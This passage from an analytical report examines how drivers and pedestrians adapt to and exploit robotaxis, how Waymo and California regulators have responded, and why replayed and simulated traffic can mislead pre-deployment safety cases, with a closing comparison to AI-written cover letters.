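*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego transportation officials called for more local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. Waymo had been open there for about ten weeks. Local officials know which streets fill with people after a ballgame, and voters can remove them from office. But Los Angeles County has 88 cities, so a trip across it could pass through several sets of rules. A workable compromise might let cities close particular streets to robotaxis at particular times while the state continues to license the cars.

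The Chronicle reports that drivers' unions are behind much of the lobbying for tighter rules. The unions are partly trying to protect jobs, but that doesn't make their complaints false. Waymo admits, for instance, that children have ridden alone, as the service employees' union complained. Uber may also have had a self-interested motive for its letter about July 4, but the letter can be judged by checking where the cars stopped.

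Some places have kept robotaxis out altogether. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, backed a plan to allow them outside New York City, but she withdrew it the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. In 2025 Boston councilors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car, an idea the Teamsters union supported. This would allow the technology but remove the reason to run a robotaxi, which is to save the cost of a driver. Toronto's residents want a similar condition for tests.

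### Attitudes, behavior and the number of complaints

Few polls measure how people act around robotaxis, and the closest measure how people feel. The TBD National Center, a transport research center at the University of Texas, surveyed 8,567 American adults and found that 22% would be comfortable walking or cycling near a driverless car and 24.5% would be comfortable driving alongside one. In October 2023, JD Power found that 27% of people in cities with robotaxis who had never ridden in a robotaxi were comfortable sharing the road with them.

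In Waymo's recordings, drivers who cut in left less room in front of the Waymo than in front of a human-driven car. These figures might still lead us to expect that most drivers keep their distance, because the recordings capture only the drivers who chose to cut in, and a nervous majority could be staying back.

A poll is also too small to track a reckless minority. If 2% of drivers regularly cut off robotaxis, a poll of 400 people, the size of the Denver one, would include about eight of them. If the share doubled to 4%, the next poll would include about 16. A rise of that size could easily occur by chance, so the poll couldn't reliably show that cut-ins on the road had doubled. These counts also assume that people admit to it, which some won't.

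Complaint counts have a different weakness, because they depend on both the number of incidents and the share that people report. If a city has 1,000 incidents and people report 2% of them, it receives 20 complaints. Suppose the city then adds a robotaxi button to its complaints app, and the share reported rises to 6% while incidents fall to 500. The city now receives 30 complaints, and an official looking only at complaints would conclude that the problem had grown by half.

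Some incidents are much easier to report than others. Neighbors of a charging lot hear the same noise every night, know its address and can organize. A cyclist who swerves around a stopped robotaxi has to work out who to tell, and a passenger will probably complain to Waymo, which doesn't have to publish the complaint. Robotaxis are also easier to blame than human drivers because the company's name is on the car, while a delivery van that blocks a bus for three minutes may never be counted.

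Nobody can therefore tell from complaints whether a robotaxi blocks buses more often than a human driver does. A transit agency could help answer that by combining the positions that buses record automatically with video from the buses, and measuring delays behind robotaxis and behind double-parked vans in the same way.

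## How operators and cities have responded

When people exploit, block or complain about robotaxis, companies can change their software or service areas, and governments can change the rules. Road users then have to adapt again because the cars no longer behave as expected. Researchers have not yet recorded the same streets before and after such a change, so the evidence comes mostly from company statements, recall filings and news reports.

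### Waymo's more assertive driving

For years, a Waymo that reached a stop sign at the same time as another car would let the other go first. By late 2025, Waymo's cars were driving more like impatient taxi drivers, according to *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said it needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

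Ludwick gave traffic flow as the reason for the change, not exploitation. It was Bindley who compared the cars to a nice guy tired of people taking advantage of him. The change should still make exploitation harder, because a car that sets off promptly leaves other people less time to push in first. It may also improve safety. In Rochester, drivers overtook the slow shuttle even when it had stopped for a pedestrian, and they might do the same to a robotaxi that hesitates.

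Bindley collected several examples of Waymo's new driving style. One driver saw two Waymos change lanes at the same time in a two-lane tunnel. At a four-way stop, a Waymo went alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signaling. A man on a crosswalk said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. One regular passenger used to find the cars too clumsy for downtown trips but now thinks they maneuver as well as an Uber driver. Ludwick gave the example that Waymos now cross a double yellow line to get around a delivery truck blocking the street, as most human drivers would.

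Other rule-breaking is harder to defend. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. This is weak evidence that Waymo chose to bend the rules, because the software may have missed the sign prohibiting the turn. A San Francisco resident also told Bindley that a friend had described a Waymo slowing at an intersection without fully stopping, but this account is secondhand, and Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely.

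The officers in San Bruno could not write a ticket because California police had no way to cite a car without a driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed that with rules it approved in April 2026, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

Software meant to keep robotaxis from blocking traffic can also cause traffic violations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software includes features that keep its cars from holding up buses. In September 2025, it widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, some Waymos stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but drove on too early, because the software had calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations and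 no collisions.

Waymo installed a fix that November, but a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. Most of the violations under investigation happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo did not connect the fault with assertive driving in its filing, and the features for buses existed before the September release. Still, those features serve the purpose Ludwick described, to keep a cautious car from getting in people's way.

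Some drivers still expect Waymos to wait. In a TikTok video described in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, Riley Rojas says she goes first at stop signs even when a Waymo has the right of way, because she knows it will stop. Other people in Austin quoted in the article think the cars have become more aggressive, and one estimates the increase at 15%. These accounts are anecdotal, and the article includes no measurements.

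Rojas and the other residents could all be right, because drivers' expectations can lag behind software changes. Suppose, hypothetically, that Waymos used to give way to a pushy driver 95% of the time and an update cut this to 60%. A driver who has had 40 encounters with the old software and 10 with the new has seen the cars give way about 88% of the time, and will push in more often than the new software justifies. The car should still brake to avoid a collision, so hard braking would probably increase. Waymo's front-to-rear injury crashes have shown no clear rise so far, but they are too rare to rule one out.

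### Obeying cones and ignoring them

Tangermann explains that the man in Denver could trap Waymos with traffic cones because the cars' software treats cones as marking a no-go zone. If the cars ignored cones, people couldn't trap them this way, but the cars might drive into road works. This trade-off is an inference from how the two problems work, since Waymo and its regulators have not publicly linked the trapped cars in Denver to the company's trouble in construction zones.

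A rough calculation shows why companies lean toward having their cars obey traffic cones. Suppose that driving into a real closure does 10,000 units of harm on average, and that waiting at a prankster's cone does 10. If *p* is the chance that the cone is real, the car should stop whenever 10,000*p* is more than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about one in 1,000. The car should therefore stop even if 99 of every 100 cones were pranks. The harm figures are invented, but any estimate that reflects the danger to road workers will give a similar answer.

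The company can do better by using more information than the cone itself. On a freeway, cones almost always mark a real closure, and a car that ignores them will be moving fast. On a city street, the car is slower and remote staff have time to look. If the cameras recorded a man getting out of a Toyota and putting a cone in front of a stopped car, staff could tell the car to go around it, provided he hadn't boxed it in. An automatic rule to ignore any single cone that someone had just put down would be riskier, because cars would also ignore a cone that a passer-by had placed beside an open manhole.

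Cones on the hood, as in the Week of Cone, are a different problem. No road crew would put one there, so software could safely treat it as a prank. But the cone would still be on the car, and Tangermann notes that cones can obstruct the cameras.

### Construction zones and the freeway order

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones or closed lanes. The company describes the first 13 cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the later ones.

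| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Waymos drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
| May 18 | Seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| November 9 | Three more incidents |
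| November 11 | California's ban on driverless Waymos on freeways takes effect |

Waymo said the spring incidents happened because its software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes wrongly put avoiding another freeway hazard first. In the second case, a car could detect the cones and still drive between them. This shows what can happen when software gives cones too little weight, which is different from distrusting them. Elliot Slade, who was riding on Highway 101 in May, said his Waymo "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

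The June update was meant to make the software better at recognizing construction zones, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. There were 11 incidents in the 40 days from October 1, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, it's unclear from these counts whether the fix helped. The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Since the cars run much the same software, one confusing closure can affect several of them.

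California's DMV restricted Waymo's driverless freeway driving, calling it an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), although the company had reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zones on Highway 101. A department spokesperson said the November incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective action (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

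Another incident that led to the order occurred on November 6, when a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The car briefly used the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has blamed the more assertive software, although that software does go around vehicles that block the road.

To get back on California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's DMV has set no timeline. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Its November recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

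Keeping Waymos off freeways is a crude but effective fix. It also moves trips onto surface streets, where the cars meet more pedestrians and cyclists, so people may get more chances to learn how the cars behave.

A second recall, filed the same day, concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. In one case, a Waymo followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and the Waymo was in a collision. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6. Hand signals could have the same weakness as cones, because pranksters can imitate them, but neither Claims Journal nor Rivers mentions anyone trying this.

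### Prosecution and lawsuits

Prosecution is most promising against people who attack robotaxis repeatedly, since stopping one person can prevent many incidents. It is less useful when the attacker leaves no damage, as in the Denver eggings. Waymo has sued vandals before, but a lawsuit in Denver would probably cost more than the cleaning did. A court order requiring the egg-thrower to stay away from its cars would help the company more than any damages it could win.

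Police have found and arrested some offenders, but whether the arrests deter other people is unknown because Waymo has not published attacks per mile before and after them.

The law has even less effect on exploitation, because stepping in front of a car or taking a short gap rarely leads to a penalty. Changing Lanes considers a system in which robotaxis record violations and cities automatically fine people identified by license plate or facial recognition. It predicts that no Western city would accept this much surveillance, and suggests that robotaxi companies avoid punishing people because any provocation could get them banned.

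The April rules let California's emergency officials tell a company to move its cars out of an area, or keep them away, within two minutes. This could help before unrest or a fire, but a car that a crowd has already surrounded can't leave.

### Separate lanes and slow streets

Cities could also keep robotaxis and pedestrians apart. Changing Lanes describes main roads reserved for automated vehicles, with curbs, bollards or fences, where people cross only at designated points. In exchange, the streets inside each neighborhood would become slow zones that everyone shares. It says Barcelona is building a similar network, though not specifically for robotaxis. Changing Lanes rejects separation as a near-term answer because existing cities have little spare space and the work would take years. A new town could build such roads from the start.

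No city has tested separate lanes or fences as a remedy for exploitation of robotaxis, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Freeways already keep pedestrians away, and Waymo's problems there have involved closed lanes and police instead of people stepping into the road. Separate lanes would therefore probably reduce exploitation by pedestrians but would not solve the cone problem. In the Dutch simulator study by Rad and colleagues, drivers accepted shorter gaps when automated cars had their own lane, so some of the conflict might move to where vehicles enter or leave those lanes. Fences would also make walking less convenient, as Millard-Ball warned.

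### Social pressure

Changing Lanes favors embarrassing people who abuse robotaxis. It suggests telling them that they are delaying a nurse on the way to work, and fitting the cars with a loud alarm or a loudspeaker through which remote staff could ask people to step away. An alarm is much cheaper than a new lane, and companies could test it by installing it in some cars and comparing how long people block cars with and without it.

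So far there is little sign that such pressure works. Rojas posted a video of herself explaining how she cuts off Waymos, and crowds have cheered people who attacked the cars. The appeal to passengers' needs is also weaker when the car is empty, as Waymo's cars often are. Alarms would also annoy neighbors, as the cars' horns did in San Francisco. Alarms might be more useful when someone is inside the car, since an attacker who heard a staff member's voice would know that people are watching and may call the police.

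### Driving away from an attacker

Waymo's current policy bars its remote staff from directing a car away while someone is standing near it. After the attack on Doug Fulop's car, SFist asked whether the car should have tried to get away from the attacker, even at the risk of hitting him or a pedestrian.

A narrower rule might avoid much of this danger. Once a rider calls for help, staff could let the car leave whenever nobody is in its path, even if someone is standing beside it. The man who attacked Fulop's car punched its windows and tried to lift it, so he was probably beside it for at least part of the six minutes. A car that accelerates at 2 meters per second squared travels 4 meters in two seconds, so the path would need to be clear only briefly.

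It is still risky for a robotaxi to move while someone is beside it, as the accidents with the Scottsdale teenager and the Cruise car showed. An attacker holding on to a door handle or the bumper could also fall under a wheel. Waymo could use dummies on a closed track to measure how close the car can safely pass, and could check video of past attacks to see how often the path was clear.

Attackers would probably adapt to the new rule by standing in front of the car, and two people could block it at both ends. The rule would therefore help riders facing one angry person more than riders facing a group, as Anders Sorman-Nilsson did.

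## What adaptation does to safety evidence gathered before deployment

Before a company launches robotaxis, it tests the car and makes assumptions about everyone else. In California it combines the two in a safety case, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A simple formula shows where other people come in:

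$$R = \sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

The rate of bad outcomes per mile is *R* = Σ *f_i* *p_i*, where *f_i* is how often situation *i* comes up per mile and *p_i* is the chance that the car handles it badly. Tests of the car measure *p*. Companies estimate *f* mostly from how people behave around human drivers. If people adapt to robotaxis, *f* changes, and the estimate of *R* can be wrong even if every test of the car was accurate.

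### What each kind of evidence assumes

| Evidence | Assumption about other people | Reaction that breaks it | Effect on the estimate | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed driving logs | They move as recorded, whatever the new car does | Any reaction, even ordinary yielding | False crashes make the car look worse; missing exploitation makes it look better | Strong for false crashes, moderate for exploitation |
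| Simulated road users trained on human traffic | They treat a robotaxi like a human driver and never learn | Exploitation | Usually too favorable | Moderate: shorter cut-in gaps on the road, learning in a driving simulator |
| Test-track scenarios | They do what engineers have thought of, as often as before | Obstruction and exploitation | Too favorable | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |
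| Miles with a safety driver | The person at the wheel makes no difference to them | Exploitation, obstruction and passenger misbehavior, once the seat is empty | Probably too favorable | Weak: case reports, no direct comparison |
| Human benchmark | They hit a robotaxi as often as they hit a human-driven car | Novelty effect, closer following | Either way | Weak: too few crashes |

In track testing, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the manufacturer has to show that representative scenarios cover the car's operational design domain. But scenarios can represent only what people have done so far. Before the summer of 2023, few engineers would have included a traffic cone placed on the hood. Once someone has thought of a trick, track testing is a good way to find out how the car responds to it, but it can't show how many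 people will try it.

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*. Test miles are good evidence of how the software drives, but weaker evidence of how people treat it. Some test drivers take over when they expect trouble from hostile drivers, as Waymo's did in Chandler. Test cars are also unfamiliar at first, and wary people may give them more room than they will later.

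The human crash rate used as a benchmark could shift too. If drivers got used to cutting in close to robotaxis and started doing it to everyone, human crash rates would rise, and robotaxis would look safer by comparison without having improved. Morris and colleagues found little sign of such spillover from the Rochester shuttle, but one slow shuttle over one summer is a weak test. An older benchmark avoids this problem but misses every other change in traffic since then.

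### Why replayed traffic fails first

In a replay, engineers take a recording of real traffic and replace the car that made it with one running the new software. Everyone else moves exactly as they did in the recording. The replay becomes unrealistic as soon as the new car does anything different from the original, because the recorded people can't react to it. This problem exists even before road users have learned anything about robotaxis.

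*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when simulated traffic replays a recording but the automated car departs from it. In each of its 2,636 scenes, the car departs for eight seconds by turning another way, moving sideways or changing speed. When the surrounding traffic followed its recorded paths, the automated car was in a collision in 83% of the scenes, and the time to collision fell below half a second in 98%. The benchmark deliberately uses scenes where the new path conflicts with the recorded traffic, so these figures don't show how often replay fails in general. They do show that replay is unreliable when other drivers would need to react.

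When a simulator replays recorded traffic, the other cars can't react to the robotaxi, so some hit it when it drives differently from the recorded car. Most of these crashes are false, since a real driver would have braked. An engineer who learns to disregard them may also disregard plausible ones, such as a tailgater hitting a robotaxi that brakes for a pedestrian. Even when the robotaxi drives exactly as the recorded car did, a replay can't show how people would respond after learning that robotaxis yield.

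Developers still use replay because it is simple and gives the software a fixed example to learn from. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes driving software that trains entirely against replayed traffic and is rewarded based on the path the recorded human driver took. If the other cars reacted to the software's driving, that path might no longer make sense as a target.

### How simulated road users react

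*Driving is a Game* (2025) describes tests with three kinds of surrounding traffic: replayed, rule-based and learned. The usual rule-based choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets each car's acceleration by a formula:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

The car's speed is *v* and its desired speed is *v₀*. The gap to the car ahead is *s*, and the desired gap is *s\**. The car's maximum acceleration is *a*, and δ, often 4, sets how quickly acceleration falls as the car nears its desired speed. At half the desired speed and twice the desired gap, the car accelerates at about 0.7*a*. At the same speed and half the desired gap, it brakes at about 3*a*.

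These cars react to a robotaxi only by following it, and nothing in the formula depends on who is driving the car ahead or on what happened last time. In nuPlan, a widely used test for driving software, the rule-based cars also stay in the middle of their lane, so they never cut in. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths and don't react at all, even though uncooperative pedestrians are the ones a robotaxi company most needs to simulate. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, explains that they are simulated this way because their behavior is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

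Simulated road users that learn from data are more lifelike than rule-based ones. SMART, a well-known program, divides movement into half-second pieces and predicts everyone's next piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. When researchers replace rule-based traffic with learned traffic, the scores of driving software change. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) tested many systems this way and found that rule-based traffic had inflated their scores. The scores dropped by different amounts, so the ranking also changed. *nuPlan-R* (2025) makes a similar replacement, and driving software that had learned from data did comparatively better. Part of these changes may come from the scoring, because some scores penalize a car for leaving the recorded human's path even when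 it drives well.

Simulated road users controlled by learned programs still respond poorly when an automated car does something unexpected. In *ReactSim-Bench*, the best of these programs caused about 0.14 collisions with the automated car per scene, compared with 0.01 when the same program also controlled the automated car. A program that controls both cars can coordinate them, which no real driver can do. Matching recorded traffic more closely didn't reliably reduce collisions. One older program was worse than another at reproducing human movement but caused less than a quarter as many collisions.

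Some developers let simulated drivers learn by trial and error instead of imitation. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving software by self-play, in which one program controls every car in the scene. On 1,000 busy scenes, the software scored 60 out of 100 in traffic controlled by the same program, 49 in SMART's traffic and 39 in replayed traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the software had adapted too closely to the drivers it trained with.

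Changing what the training rewarded also produced aggressive, normal and cautious simulated drivers. The software did worse among cautious drivers (44) than among aggressive ones (58), perhaps because slow traffic kept it from reaching its goal in time. Testing with varied drivers is better than testing with one kind, but each of these drivers keeps the same style however often it encounters the car.

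### Why simulated drivers don't learn to exploit

Nearly all the recordings that these programs imitate show people who had little experience with robotaxis. Waymo's public clips date from before 2021. Zhang and colleagues, who compared the clips with helicopter footage from Phoenix, point out that cutting traffic into 20-second pieces also removes information about how drivers adapt over longer periods. A program trained on such clips can learn that drivers brake for a merging car, but not that a driver who has seen the same car give way 20 times stops braking for it.

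The way simulated road users are scored also discourages modeling people who exploit robotaxis. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), Waymo's own challenge for simulated road users rates them by how probable they make the recorded human movements. A simulated driver that cut in closer than the people in the recordings would score lower, even if it better predicted how drivers in Phoenix behave today. In their survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note that rule-based models also struggle to reproduce the adaptation seen in real traffic.

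A company could train simulated drivers and pedestrians against its own software, rewarding them for saving time and letting them remember earlier encounters. They would probably find ways to exploit the car, much as people learned to get past the car in Sagheb and colleagues' driving simulator. The company would learn which exploits are possible but not how common they will be, because that depends on how much real people value a few seconds and how much they mind being rude.

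Safety tests can also use human players. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) presents a simulator in which a person drives one of the cars and can swerve in front of the automated car, stop in front of it or block its path. In the published test, the researchers recorded the person's maneuvers once and replayed them against different driving software. This makes the comparison fair, but as in any replay, the person can't respond to what each car does. Inviting the same players back for dozens of sessions against one version of the software would come closer to what happens in a city.

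### A worked example

Simulators used by traffic engineers have the same limitation. Alhuraish and colleagues note that these simulators take their cut-in gaps from studies of human drivers only, and conclude that the simulators underestimate how often and how closely people cut in front of automated cars.

The following example is illustrative, because its braking rates are invented. Suppose a robotaxi has to brake hard after 2% of cut-ins that leave less than 10 m and after 0.5% of the rest. In Waymo's recordings, 51.8% of cut-ins ahead of human-driven cars left less than 10 m. A simulator with those gaps would predict hard braking after

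$$0.518 \times 2\% + 0.482 \times 0.5\% = 1.28\%$$

of cut-ins. Ahead of Waymos the share was 68.0%, which gives 1.52%, about a fifth more. The car is no worse at handling any given gap, but it has to deal with a different mix of gaps. If drivers also cut in a fifth more often per mile, hard braking per mile would rise by about 43%.

Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on how risk varies with gap length. The 2% figure assigns the same risk to a 3 m gap as to a 9 m gap, but gaps under 5 m were less common ahead of Waymos than ahead of human-driven cars (9.1% against 14.4%). The second column below assigns much higher risk to very short gaps while keeping the average for gaps under 10 m ahead of human drivers at 2%.

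| Chance of hard braking | Same risk for all gaps under 10 m | Very short gaps riskier |
|---|---|---|
| After a gap under 5 m | 2% | 5% |
| After a gap of 5 to 10 m | 2% | 0.85% |
| After a gap of 10 m or more | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **All cut-ins, with gaps as ahead of human drivers** | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| **All cut-ins, with gaps as ahead of Waymos** | 1.52% | 1.12% |

Both columns give the same result in traffic that treats the robotaxi like a human driver, so no test in such traffic could distinguish them. With the second set of risks, though, people's adaptation reduces hard braking by about an eighth. The effect changes sign once a gap under 5 m is roughly three times as likely to cause hard braking as one of 5 to 10 m. A company therefore needs to know in some detail how its car's risk varies with the gap.

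Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 m of extra room when another car might cut in. That would make each cut-in safer, but it would also leave a larger space to cut into. Drivers would respond to the extra room, so the company would have to measure the gaps they cut into again, as the theory of performative prediction implies.

### Indicators that move before crashes

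Engineers can attach a measurement to each claim in a safety case to check whether the claim still holds. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) calls these measurements safety performance indicators. For the claim that drivers leave robotaxis as much room as they leave other cars, a natural indicator is the share of cut-ins that leave a gap under 10 m. For pedestrians, it could be how often someone steps out close in front of a robotaxi that has the right of way. The company should divide the number of these incidents by the number of people waiting at the curb, not by miles driven, or the figure will rise whenever the service expands into a busier area.

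Changes in behavior can be detected soonest in the gaps drivers leave when they cut in. About 140 cut-ins of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 68.0% and a 51.8% share of short gaps. Detecting the difference between hard-braking rates of 1.52% and 1.28% takes about 37,000 of each kind, and detecting a 20% rise in rear-end injury crashes could take years of driving by Waymo's fleet.

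Monitoring should cover other road users' behavior as well as the robotaxi's. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* calls for an early indication if the system's response departs from what passed the assessment. But a robotaxi could respond to every cut-in exactly as it did in testing while the cut-ins got closer each month. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which covers a BMW system for private cars, comes closer to what is needed because it also includes monitoring for real-world conditions that depart from the developers' assumptions. It gives the example of a team that works around the clock to review every maneuver in which a car brings itself to a minimal risk condition.

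California collects some of these indicators. Its 2026 rules replaced reports of disengagements, the moments when a test car's automated driving ended, with reports that include hard braking. Braking counts as hard if it slows the car by at least 3 meters per second and exceeds 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. Companies must report what triggered the braking, how far away that was and how fast the car was approaching it, which is enough to identify most cut-ins.

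California's rule on reporting hard braking applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so it misses slower city streets, where most people cross. It also applies only to testing. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a company with a deployment permit reports crashes, mileage and immobilized cars, but not hard braking. The state therefore stops receiving hard-braking data just as the public starts to get used to the cars.

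Reports of immobilized cars continue every quarter after deployment. They include how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Anyone with access to both these reports and the ride counts that companies give the Public Utilities Commission could calculate blockages per 1,000 trips.

### Staggered launches

A rising indicator doesn't show that people are adapting, because a software update or a new street layout could also raise it. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue more generally that ordinary methods for detecting a change in data can't establish whether the deployed model caused it.

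A company can separate the effect of local experience from that of citywide changes, such as new software, by opening districts one at a time in random order. Suppose that in the first district, the share of cut-ins that leave less than 10 m rises from 60% in the opening week to 68% after six months. The second district then opens, and its share in the opening week is 63%. Citywide changes probably account for three points of the eight-point rise, and six months of local experience would account for the other five. With only two districts, some of this could be due to chance or differences in the streets, so a real study would need more districts. Fixed cameras in districts that haven't opened yet would also show whether people were changing how they treat human drivers.

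Because drivers travel between districts, some in the second will already have learned about robotaxis in the first. This would raise the second district's opening figure and make experience look less important than it is. Larger districts would reduce the problem. Waiting longer between openings gives people more time to learn, but also lets more of them learn elsewhere. In Gower-Winter and colleagues' simulations, which had no such spillover, short trials often missed weak effects that longer ones found.

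### Limits that trigger a review

An indicator is more useful if the company and the regulator agree in advance what level requires action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service gives 50,000 rides a week and expects two blockages per 1,000 rides, or 100 a week. If blockages were independent, chance would typically move the total by about 10, so a limit of 130 would rarely give a false alarm. But if each person who blocks the cars does it 10 times a week, the total would pass 130 by chance about one week in seven. The limit should therefore account for the number of people involved as well as the number of blockages.

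The baseline must stay fixed. If blockages rise by 1% a week and the company compares each week only with the last, no single increase will look alarming, but the rate will grow by two-thirds in a year. Retraining can hide change in the same way, because forecasts can stay accurate while gaps shrink, so the company should also compare new gaps with those from before the launch.

A review needs options short of ending the service. Under its deployment rules, the California DMV can reduce the number of cars on the road each day, the area they serve or the hours they run, or require a person on board. It lifts the restriction once the company submits data showing it has dealt with the problem. But drivers who have learned to push in front of robotaxis won't unlearn it in a few weeks, so adaptation may be harder to reverse than a software fault.

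### Fleet size

Testing conditions differ from deployment partly because companies usually test with fewer cars than they later put into service, which gives road users less practice with them. Someone who sees a robotaxi once a month needs more than eight years to reach 100 encounters, while someone who sees one every day needs a little over three months. If people need dozens of encounters to learn to exploit the cars, a small test fleet may never encounter much of this behavior.

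Robotaxis also encounter each other. If they make up 1% of traffic, about one in 10,000 random meetings between two cars involves two robotaxis. At 10%, it is about one in 100. These meetings can cause problems that testing a single car would not reveal. In a San Francisco parking lot, for example, Waymos set off each other's horns. Several stalled robotaxis can also block a road where traffic could get around one.

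California's rules partly account for this. The safety case can include the expected fleet size, and companies must say whether an immobilized car was one of several blocking a lane within 50 meters of each other. However, a deployed service needs an amended permit only for changes on a set list, which covers new areas, road types, vehicle models and operating hours, and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. A larger fleet isn't on the list, so a company could multiply its cars within an approved area without that kind of amendment, although the state could cut the number afterward.

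### If the crash record is good, does this matter?

Defenders of robotaxis can point to Waymo's crash record after launch, which covers 271 million driverless miles and already includes the effect of any adaptation that occurred. Waymo estimates 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Even if further adaptation raised its injury crash rate by a fifth, the reduction would still be about 78%. The rate would have to rise more than fivefold to cancel the whole benefit.

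The crash record largely rules out that adaptation has so far made Waymo's cars more dangerous than human drivers, but it does not show that adaptation is harmless. The reduction relative to human drivers is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where other drivers' behavior matters most. A 20% rise in those crashes would cut the reduction from 48% to about 38%. Better software could also be offsetting worse behavior by other drivers, and the record leaves out trapped riders, blocked buses and hard braking that prevents a crash.

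A good safety record after launch does not show that the tests before launch were sound. Cruise also tested its cars before launching, and it lost its permits. A test can predict the right crash rate by accident if it underestimates both how cautious people are around a new car and how bold they become later, because the two errors can cancel out. The record is also little help to a company with no driverless miles of its own, because its cars will drive differently and people may treat them differently. A regulator could let such a company start with a small fleet and expand it only while gaps and blockages stay within agreed limits.

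## Evidence from other AI systems that change their surroundings

Nobody has recorded the same streets before and after robotaxis arrived, but some websites have records from before and after an AI system launched. These records show how quickly people react to a new system and what happens to judgments that relied on how people behaved before it.

### Cover letters and résumés

On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs, released a tool that writes a cover letter for a job post in one click. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied 5.8 million applications, from three months before the launch to five months after, and measured how closely the wording of each letter matched the job post.

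Before the tool launched, a worker whose letter was one standard deviation more tailored than another applicant's for the same job was about 17% more likely to win it. After the launch, workers used the tool for about 17% of letters, and the link between tailoring and callbacks (employers contacting the applicant) weakened by 52%. This drop came in the first month and lasted. Employers began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake.

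Few employers on the site hire often enough to learn from their own mistakes within a month, so they probably reacted to news about AI or to a sudden increase in polished letters. Employers who had hired in the previous three months discounted tailoring by 51%, compared with 28.5% for the rest. The tool may not be the only cause, because OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks earlier and every employer on the site was exposed to both.

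Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site and found that tailored applications had predicted whether a worker would complete the job successfully, but stopped doing so once AI writing tools were common. So employers were right to give tailoring less weight. Hiring software trained on letters from before 2023 would have kept rewarding it. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carry no information, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. That may overstate the real change, since tailoring still had about half its old influence on callbacks.

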